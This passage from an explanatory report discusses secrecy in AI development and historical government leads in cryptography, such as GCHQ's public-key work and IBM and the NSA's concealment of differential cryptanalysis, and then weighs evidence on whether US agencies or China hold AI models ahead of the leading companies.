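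Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make such a system safe after everything else is finished. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can do this work and keep its lead. If several rivals are only a month behind, it would lose the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if the safety measures make the system slower. Publishing algorithms and code brings rivals closer together, because they then differ mainly in computing power and data. It also increases the number of rivals, and so the chance that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

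Bostrom recognises that secrecy has a drawback here too, since it makes a small group more likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He suggests that a developer could be open early on and become secretive later, but notes that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI had made openness part of its brand when he wrote, and has since become more secretive, roughly as he described.

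Secrecy may give a leading company less extra time than this argument assumes. Leading companies still learn one another's methods when researchers change jobs, and if computing power matters as much as Mertens and colleagues found, hiding an algorithm adds only modestly to a lead. A pause is also sometimes possible in a close race. OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable systems in autumn 2026, when Anthropic was about level with it, but the pause was much shorter than six months.

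The race argument is also easier for a company to abuse than the misuse argument. A company could use it to justify withholding almost any technical detail, including the hardware behind GPT-4, so a company that relies on it can't be expected to withhold only the dangerous details.

### Publishing safety research

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. A rival that copies Fernhill's method for detecting deception makes everyone safer, including Fernhill, and reduces Fernhill's lead much less than if it copied Fernhill's method for making a model more capable. Bostrom also suggests that outside researchers can help more with safety than with capability, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

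OpenAI made this distinction in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that it would publish less of its research but that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its publication policy.

Safety research and capabilities research are not always separable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Publishing a safeguard can also help people defeat it. Grover's developers found that filtering its articles through their own detector left ones that were harder to catch, at least until they retrained the detector on them. A company could reasonably publish the principle behind a filter for questions about biological weapons while keeping its exact rules secret.

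Developers can often disclose safety problems and test results without explaining how they built the model. After OpenAI explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, other developers could look for the same faults in their own models, even though OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the training method. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, distinguishes technical information, such as code and data, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts, and notes Bostrom's view that openness about strategic information is likely to be beneficial.

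## How governments have kept computing research secret

A government can threaten some researchers with prison if they disclose their work, whereas OpenAI could only ask Connor Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. The United States has the best-documented legal tools for keeping research secret. The best-documented cases of a state getting ahead of open science are in cryptography, the study of ciphers and how to break them.

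### Classification and review before publication

Under an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009, an official with classification authority can classify information only after concluding that its release could damage national security. The official then marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. Most classified records become public after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information about codes and codebreaking. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

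US classification normally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including its contractors' work. Private researchers are usually free to publish their own ideas. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because a 1946 law makes it secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress has passed no comparable law for computing.

Employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, must submit anything they write about their work for review before publishing it, even after they leave. Reviewers remove classified material, and an author who disagrees can appeal and eventually go to court. Publishing without review is risky. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't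 claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take his earnings from it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop people from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never worked for it. Suppose Fernhill, the fictional company from earlier sections, applies for a patent on a new cipher. The patent office compares the application with a list of sensitive technologies and shows it to a defence agency if it matches. If the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. Fernhill then can't publish the invention, discuss it with outsiders or get a patent, and an employee who deliberately breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. The order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. Fernhill can claim compensation,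 but it would struggle to prove its losses because it can't show the invention to customers.

Britain has a similar system. Its patent office screens every application by computer, and an inventor who withdraws the application still has to keep the secret, according to Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish*.

In the 2025 fiscal year, 6,543 American secrecy orders were in effect, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since, adds that the government imposed 102 orders that year and removed 30. Neither source is official, but their numbers fit the patent office's count of 6,471 a year earlier, given in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

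Few of these orders seem to concern new secret ciphers. Agencies imposed 674 orders in the five years to September 2024, of which the Navy sponsored 367 and the NSA only two. Just 76 applied to private inventors whose work had no government backing, and the Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions the government helped to develop. Outsiders can't tell how many orders involve software, because the government hasn't released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out. Orders against private inventors may violate the constitutional right to free speech, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of nobody who had challenged one in court on that ground.

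A secrecy order can't stop someone from using an invention they never try to patent. Most AI developers keep their training methods as trade secrets, so those methods never go through the patent review that can lead to an order.

### Export controls and the 1985 directive

Export controls restrict which technologies people can send abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, where explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague may count as an export. For decades the U.S. government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann, who released the encryption program PGP in 1991, was under criminal investigation for about three years after copies spread abroad, but prosecutors never charged him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the government in 1995 so he could publish a cipher, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech.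 The government moved most commercial encryption to milder rules in 1996 and relaxed those rules in 2000.

University research mostly escapes export controls because of a Cold War policy. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American research, so in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel studied how technology was leaking. It found that universities and open scientific publication contributed little. Three years later President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Its text, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

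The directive says that the results of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". A federal agency that wants to control research it funds at a university or laboratory has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. An agency that funds a professor's work on ciphers therefore can't just call the results sensitive and ask her to hold them back. But the policy doesn't cover a company's proprietary research, and it allows any restriction that a statute imposes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole.

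Later administrations kept the directive. Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, confirmed it in 2001 (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*), and Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes it as still current. The government has instead put more conditions on who can take part in research. Congress has barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research that universities do with any of 130 listed foreign institutions, most of them Chinese. In August 2026, the department gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations (Mondaq, *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report*, 2026). A White House strategy released the same day calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects (MeriTalk, *White House Strategy Sets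 National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*). These measures don't make professors' published results secret, but they could discourage some of the work.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

With a traditional cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely before they can communicate. In January 1970 James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ suggested a way round this in an internal report. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them. Ellis couldn't find a practical way to do it, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in November 1973.

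Cocks's method was a special case of what is now called RSA. In a toy example of RSA, the receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The secret exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and only someone who knows the two primes can easily calculate the secret exponent. Anybody can factor 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factor a product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

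In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. He didn't write it up until August 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the same method that November, along with the general idea that Ellis had already conceived. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised RSA in 1977, and *Scientific American* described it that August.

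GCHQ was therefore almost seven years ahead on the idea and three years and nine months ahead on RSA. It gained little from either lead, apparently because the equipment of the time was too slow for the calculations. It didn't reveal its work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, and by then other people had built an industry around public-key encryption.

### The hidden strength of DES

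The longest documented lead of secret research over public research began at IBM. In the early 1970s, a bank asked the company for a way to encrypt the messages from its cash machines. The resulting cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Since the NSA had advised IBM, many people suspected that the agency had built in a secret weakness.

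Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of DES, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known by 1974 about a powerful attack that open researchers hadn't discovered, and had designed DES to resist it. IBM called it the "T attack", and it is now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the team didn't publish the design principles because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

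The attack uses pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes a message with the key by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If messages *a* and *b* both go through this step with the same key *k*, the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

An attacker therefore knows how the two results differ without knowing the key. DES then passes them through lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Ideally, all 16 possible differences in the output would be about equally likely. In one of Coppersmith's examples, only eight occur, and one of those occurs a quarter of the time. An attacker can link several such tendencies over the cipher's 16 rounds to predict the final difference for a small fraction of message pairs. Each correct prediction gives a clue to the key.

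IBM couldn't remove these tendencies, so it limited them. It designed each S-box so that a given input difference would produce any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. It also arranged the cipher so that any chain of predictions had to pass through many S-boxes. If the S-boxes behave independently, a chain that passes through *n* of them succeeds with probability at most (1/4)ⁿ. For 20 S-boxes, that is less than one in a trillion.

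Researchers working in the open discovered the same attack much later. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988. Sean Murphy published a paper using the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir published theirs soon afterwards. Their best attack on DES required the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages for the attacker. This made the attack impractical, so IBM's precautions had worked.

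The NSA's lead may have been longer than the 16 years from 1974 to 1990, since nobody has published the date on which it first knew of the attack. But in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, published a different attack that didn't require the attacker to choose the messages. It needed about 140 trillion of them at first, and an improved version he published in 1994 needed only about nine trillion. The designers of DES had not specially protected it against this attack, so either the NSA didn't know about the attack in the 1970s, or it knew and didn't tell IBM.

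### The dispute over reviewing papers

Once academics started working on ciphers, the NSA could no longer keep cryptography secret just by controlling its own staff. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that presenting cryptography papers at its conference could break the export rules. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' work himself that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler designed by inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders after public protests.

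In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it wouldn't fund part of a proposed project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected, fearing the agency would then have a say in what he published. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, argued that academic papers could alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their ciphers and lead them to change systems the NSA was reading. Academics replied that businesses and citizens also needed secure ciphers, and that only open research would show which ones were safe.

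In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review as a compromise. Researchers could send a paper to the NSA before publishing, the agency could ask for changes, and the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research without keeping much secret.

Some researchers sent in their papers, but the scheme could keep a paper secret only if everyone with a copy cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers. Somebody passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

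### Why the agencies could get ahead

In the early 1970s, it was unusually easy for a state to dominate cryptography. Almost nobody outside government was working on it, so a discovery could go unmatched for years. Hellman later recalled that colleagues had called him crazy for trying to compete with the NSA. When physicists stopped publishing about nuclear fission in the 1940s, an observant reader could notice that papers were missing. Secrecy in cryptography was harder to notice because so few papers had been published openly.

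One employer in each country also hired most of the cipher specialists. A mathematician who wanted to work on ciphers in Britain went to GCHQ and had no rival company to take its methods to. Today's AI developers lose secrets mainly when employees move to rivals. The DES team was an exception because it worked at IBM, but IBM chose to cooperate with the NSA and had little to gain from helping other cipher designers.

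The research itself left few traces. Cocks found his method in an evening at home, where security rules didn't allow him to write it down. Codebreaking could require a lot of machinery, but an idea about prime numbers didn't require a building, a supplier or heavy electricity use that outsiders might notice.

Finally, a codebreaking method is valuable mostly while its targets don't know about it, because a foreign government that learns how the NSA reads its messages can change its cipher. Both agencies therefore had a strong reason to say nothing even after outsiders had made the same discovery, since admitting their own earlier work would reveal how much they had known and when. Companies, by contrast, have a reason to announce their results, because doing so can bring in customers and investors.

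### How open research caught up

These conditions weakened as the field grew. Academics held the first annual CRYPTO conference in 1981, and banks, phone companies and software firms began hiring cryptographers too. The Cryptology ePrint Archive now adds around 2,000 papers a year.

By the 1990s the NSA's lead over public researchers had narrowed, in the case of one hash function to about four years. In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed. A year later the government announced that the NSA had found a flaw. It added one small operation to correct the flaw but didn't explain what the flaw was. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on the original version and showed that the correction blocked it.

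The government also changed how it chose ciphers. To replace DES, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for civilian standards, held an open competition. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and their designers had to explain their choices. Other cryptographers attacked the designs in public and broke one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2003 the NSA approved AES for information classified up to Top Secret. The best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key is only about four times faster than trying every key.

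An agency can still try to exploit people's trust in a standard. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. About 14 months later, two Microsoft researchers publicly pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output, but some products went on using it for years. Leaked documents later strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

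In 2012 researchers found a spying program called Flame on computers in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate, which let them disguise the program as a Windows update. They constructed two files with the same MD5 hash, so the signature Microsoft's system gave the harmless file was also valid for theirs. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, analysed the forgery and found that it used an unpublished technique for creating such hash collisions. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame, but neither government confirmed this.

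Flame is weak evidence that states are far ahead of open researchers, though it is often cited as proof. Its forged certificate was dated February 2010. Stevens and his colleagues published their own method for making this kind of collision in 2007 and used it to forge a certificate in 2008. Flame's makers used a different method, which may have been better in some respects, but they are not known to have done anything that open researchers couldn't.

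### Was the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead?

People discussing secret AI online sometimes claim that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in cryptography. One version comes from a forum user who says he used to work in the field. The table compares this claim with the dated cases and adds Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine that Britain built during the Second World War and was using two years before the American computer ENIAC became public.

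| Secret work | In secret by | Open match | Lead | When outsiders learned of the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | February 1944 | ENIAC, February 1946 | 2 years | 1975, after about 31 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | 1997, after about 28 years |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | 1997, after about 24 years |
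| Public key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years | 1997, after about 23 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1994, after 20 years |
| Flaw in the first Secure Hash Algorithm | 1994 | 1998 | About 4 years | The existence of a flaw, at once |
| Flame's type of MD5 collision | February 2010 | 2007, by another method | None shown | June 2012, after about 2 years |

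None of the leads reaches 20 years, and most are under five. The figure of 20 to 30 years fits the last column much better. GCHQ took a quarter of a century to reveal its work on public-key encryption, and people may have mistaken that delay for the length of its lead.

Governments may have had longer leads than the table shows, because it includes only secrets that later became public. If the NSA discovered something in 2005 that open researchers won't find until 2030, the table would not include it. Agencies also choose what to declassify, and they have more reason to reveal an old success that outsiders have already matched than one they still use.

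But an agency with a general lead of 20 to 30 years would be unlikely to publish a hash function in 1993 and then have to correct it a year later. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described the NSA stealing keys, exploiting faulty software and putting pressure on companies, which would be much less necessary if it could break modern ciphers mathematically. They also mentioned investment in new codebreaking methods, so it may have made some breakthroughs. In 2022 the NSA selected publicly developed algorithms to protect national security systems against future quantum computers. It evidently trusted them with its own government's secrets, though it may have had better ones that it didn't want to reveal.

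## Whether a government has AI ahead of the companies

IBM and the NSA kept an attack on ciphers secret for about 16 years before open researchers published it, so it is reasonable to ask whether some agency is now hiding a better AI model. A government is ahead of the companies only if it can do something with AI that company staff can't do with their best unreleased models. Early access to a company's model would put an agency ahead of the public but not the company's staff.

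### The case for a hidden lead

The argument that a government has a hidden lead in AI starts from past secret projects. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans first heard of it in August 1945. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. But no company was trying to sell atomic bombs or stealth aircraft to the public. A physicist who wanted to work on the bomb in 1943 had to join the government's project, whereas an AI specialist can do frontier work at a company, usually for much more than the government pays.

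Governments have a motive to develop AI ahead of the companies. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that it would not be misplaced to call the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The NSA also collects more data than its analysts can sift, according to a 2022 article quoted in Schneier's *Interview with the Head of the NSA’s Research Directorate*, so it has a practical need for AI. But these are equally good reasons to buy the best model from a company, which is quicker than building one.

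A government lead in AI is more plausible than critics tend to admit, because governments can keep budgets secret. As one reply in the forum thread *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* points out, a government can't spend a trillion dollars without anybody noticing. But companies spend much of their money on serving customers, which a secret programme wouldn't need to do. If an agency bought 100,000 advanced chips at $50,000 each, including servers and networking, it would pay $5 billion. US intelligence spending passed $100 billion in 2024, and the government publishes the total but not how most of it is divided. Officials could probably hide $5 billion in it over several years, though they would have to keep spending to stay ahead.

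A secret programme could also use everything that outsiders publish, though this was a bigger advantage in 2019, when companies still described their best methods. By Epoch AI's estimates, an agency that started from the best open-weight model in 2026 would have been roughly four to ten months behind the best closed models on the market. It would have been further behind any models that companies had not released. Public research could bring a government close to the frontier, but the government would need important methods of its own to overtake companies that kept improving.

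### Chips, power, data and people

A government that can pay for chips also needs somewhere to run them. A hundred thousand chips of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation need about 200 megawatts, including cooling, which is roughly the average electricity use of 160,000 American homes. The NSA's large data centre in Utah was designed for 65 megawatts, and journalists knew its location, cost and power supply before it opened. An agency could rent space from a cloud company instead, but some of that company's staff would know about the project.

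Intelligence agencies have data that companies can't lawfully obtain, such as intercepted messages. These messages would help a model follow foreign military radio traffic but would do little to improve its programming or mathematics. The law also limits what agencies can collect and use. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence* notes that the CIA and NSA can't gather intelligence inside the United States and face strict limits on handling information about Americans abroad. Companies can license data, pay experts to write examples and learn from how millions of customers use their products.

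Specialists may be the hardest thing for a government to get. The standard federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay their best researchers many times that. Contractors can pay more, but security clearances normally require US citizenship, and many leading researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries. A secret programme would also have to stop its researchers from taking their knowledge to a company.

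A secret government AI programme is still possible, but it would differ greatly from GCHQ's work on public-key encryption, which needed a few mathematicians and no special equipment.

### What officials have said

Gilbert Herrera became head of the NSA's Research Directorate in 2021, after almost 40 years at Sandia National Laboratories. In The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023), he said part of the directorate's job was to help "prevent technology surprise on the inside". Asked about AI, he said it was developing "much faster than I ever expected" and that its progress in writing was "beyond belief". Although he had worked with AI for some time, he had never thought it could help research, but he was beginning to change his mind.

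He told MeriTalk about a year later that ChatGPT had been "a fundamental change in AI", because it could do things people normally associate with human behaviour. He added that large language models were expensive to create but cheap to use. His comments are consistent with the NSA watching companies make the breakthroughs. But they are weak evidence by themselves, because he would also have had good reason to sound impressed by ChatGPT if the NSA had been hiding a better model.

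Officials elsewhere have described their agencies similarly. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's head of AI, said "We're not a research organization" when explaining why the agency needed academics and outside laboratories (Vanderbilt University, 2025). In Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, a British source said the country's intelligence agencies had tried to be "very, very fast followers of the frontier models". The article also reports that many American agencies insisted on building their own software around companies' chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public versions.

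Members of Congress who oversee intelligence are more informative sources, because they receive classified briefings. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that DeepSeek's release of R1 had caught the intelligence agencies off guard. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the agencies needed early access to companies' models that could be used for hacking and defence. Neither could have revealed a secret programme, but Himes chose to campaign for this access, and he would have had less reason to do so if he knew the agencies had better models.

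There is some evidence on the other side. The CIA's technology chief oversaw a ChatGPT-like tool that thousands of analysts used for unclassified material, and Fortune (2024) reported that the agency's other language-model projects were secret. Fortune (2024) also reported that a private firm used generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl trafficking for US agencies. OpenAI published GPT-2 that same year, so this early use doesn't show that the firm had a model far ahead of public research.

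### Too few chips to run the newest models

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that a shortage of advanced chips was preventing the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using companies' newest models on classified networks. These networks are physically separate from the public internet, so analysts can't send requests to a company's ordinary data centre. The agencies wanted Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power. According to Key4biz, the White House had approved a confidential request for $9 billion to buy them.

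Congress still had to approve the money. Cybersecitalia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* adds that the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get computing power sooner, and that the agencies had previously invested too little in suitable buildings and equipment. Even with the full $9 billion, they would have waited a long time for Amazon and other suppliers to build classified data centres for the new chips.

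After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. The $9 billion request was about 1.2% of that. But the government wouldn't have to match the four companies' total spending to train one model. $9 billion would buy 180,000 chips at $50,000 each, enough for a frontier training run if the agencies put them all in one place.

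Running a model for some thousands of analysts usually takes far fewer chips than training one at the frontier, so if the agencies didn't have enough chips to run models for their analysts in May 2026, they probably weren't training a frontier model. The officials behind the story may have exaggerated the shortage to help get the money, and a separate programme could have had plenty of chips that ordinary analysts couldn't use. But if the government already had something better for the CIA and NSA to run, it would be odd to leave them short of the newest company models.

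### The NSA and Anthropic

The NSA began using Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting the model to about 40 organisations, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The Pentagon, which has authority over the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using the company's technology. The NSA would have had little reason to seek this exception if it had an equally good model of its own.

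Anthropic also placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The NSA was reportedly using the model for offensive hacking, though it was unclear whether the engineers took part in operations. Their presence suggests that even one of the government's most technically skilled agencies needed the company's help to make full use of the model.

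On 12 June the government itself interrupted this arrangement by imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). On 26 June the government let a restricted group of American partners use Mythos again.

The NSA responded by seeking more company models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) describes this as part of an effort to acquire leading AI technology faster. In September, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate said the NSA was still "looking at how to use an AI" to sort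 through more of its data, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (Defense One, 2026).

A spy agency would want to examine companies' models even if it had a better one, to find out what criminals and foreign governments could do with them. Kosiba's remark is therefore weaker evidence than the NSA's reliance on Mythos for its own operations.

### A warning about encryption

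If the NSA had better AI than the companies, it would probably use it on codebreaking early. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that this "spooked" the NSA and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work.

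On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive networks to move to stronger encryption faster. It said AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

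The obvious explanation for the NSA's alarm is that companies' AI found weaknesses it didn't know about. Another possible explanation is that the NSA had known about them for years and was using them to read foreign messages. It would then have had a reason to ask the companies to stop, and to call for upgrades only once it expected other countries to find the weaknesses too. The episode is therefore good evidence against a hidden lead in AI but weaker evidence against one in codebreaking, where the NSA has its own mathematicians and long-classified tools.

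### Where a government could still be ahead

The government probably has versions of companies' models that ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. It is less likely than the public Claude to reject documents with classified markings, and is better at languages that government users need. According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This can put agencies ahead of the public for a while, but not ahead of the company, whose staff built the model and can usually run it without the public safeguards.

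The government may have a more lasting advantage in models adapted with classified data. It can connect a model to classified documents without changing the model's weights, much as a chatbot searches the web. Analysts then get answers based on secret material, but the model itself is no better. The government can also train the model further on that material, which changes the weights.

Suppose the NSA has thousands of hours of intercepted radio traffic in a dialect that rarely appears online, along with its linguists' translations. A company's model might translate the dialect badly because its training data contains so little of it. The NSA could further train that model, or an open-weight one, on the recordings and get much better translations. This would cost far less than training a frontier model, and no company could match the results without the recordings.

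Training on secret data also has drawbacks. A model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them to someone who isn't cleared to see them. An agency therefore has to protect the model as carefully as its most sensitive source, or train separate versions for different groups of analysts. When a better company model comes out, the agency has to repeat the training. Even a model that translated military radio traffic very well would be weak evidence that the government was ahead in general-purpose AI.

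A government could also plausibly be ahead in specialised hacking and surveillance tools. The NSA has worked on voice recognition for decades, and a model is more useful for hacking if it can use the agency's secret list of software flaws and its knowledge of foreign networks. With Mythos and those resources, the NSA could probably do things that Anthropic couldn't do with Mythos alone. The agency publishes some less sensitive work, such as a tool for forecasting cyber threats that it developed with the Georgia Tech Research Institute (NSA, 2025), but published projects can't show how good its secret tools are.

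### The national laboratories

The US Energy Department's national laboratories are a better place to look for a government-trained model than the CIA, because they have very large supercomputers and experienced staff. The most powerful one publicly known in 2025 was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which simulates nuclear weapons. It has 44,544 AMD processors, each capable of about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second at the precision often used for AI training. If a training run achieved 35% of that speed, 100 days would give:

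44,544 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is about 13 times the figure in Epoch AI's data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used nearly four times as much, about 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4 in mid-2025. El Capitan could therefore have trained a very capable model, but matching the biggest company runs would have meant stopping its weapons work for about a year.

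The laboratories' known projects rely partly on companies. In 2025 Los Alamos installed an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer for scientists at three weapons laboratories. Argonne, near Chicago, has been developing its own models for science, called AuroraGPT. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Solstice would provide much of the hardware needed to train a frontier model, but the laboratory would still need the people and methods. Solstice is weak evidence of a hidden programme because the government announced it publicly, though the machine could make one easier to start.

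### What is known about China

China's government has openly supported frontier research. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced WuDao 2.0, a model with ten times as many weights as GPT-3. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since produced the country's best-known language models.

Published military work has been less advanced. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The project was small in scale, and the researchers trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. CSET researchers examined the Chinese army's contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that it also buys AI from outside suppliers, including private companies and universities.

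Other evidence is indirect. US export controls have restricted China's access to the best chips, although smuggling and Chinese-made chips have reduced the effect. CyberScoop reported that in September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of trying to distil American frontier models illegally. Those companies would have less reason to do this if their government had a better model and was willing to share it.

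These sources can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. Papers and public contract notices leave out the most sensitive work, and China has no independent legislature or free press that might expose it. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so officials may be able to use a company's unreleased model without outsiders finding out. That would only give the government the same model the company has.

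### What would change the conclusion

As of early December 2026, the US government was very unlikely to have a general-purpose model better than the companies' best. The evidence is strongest for the intelligence agencies, whose spending requests, statements and use of Mythos all support this conclusion. It is weaker for the Energy Department, which has much more computing power of its own, and weaker still for China. Chinese officials reveal less, so the evidence there consists more of the country's chip shortage and the strength of its companies. Governments quite likely lead in translating intercepted messages or hacking particular targets, but this is hard to confirm.

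It would be much more plausible that a government leads in AI generally if a budget document or credible witness showed that an agency was training a model from scratch at the scale the leading companies do, or if the NSA stopped using outside models for its most demanding work without losing any capability. A declassified evaluation in which a government model beat the companies' best internal models on a wide range of tasks would be nearly conclusive.

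The government could also get ahead without training a model itself. The June export controls showed that it can take a model off the market within days. If it made a company hand over its best model and barred the company's staff from using it, the government would lead until somebody else built an equally good one.

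## How outsiders estimate hidden capabilities

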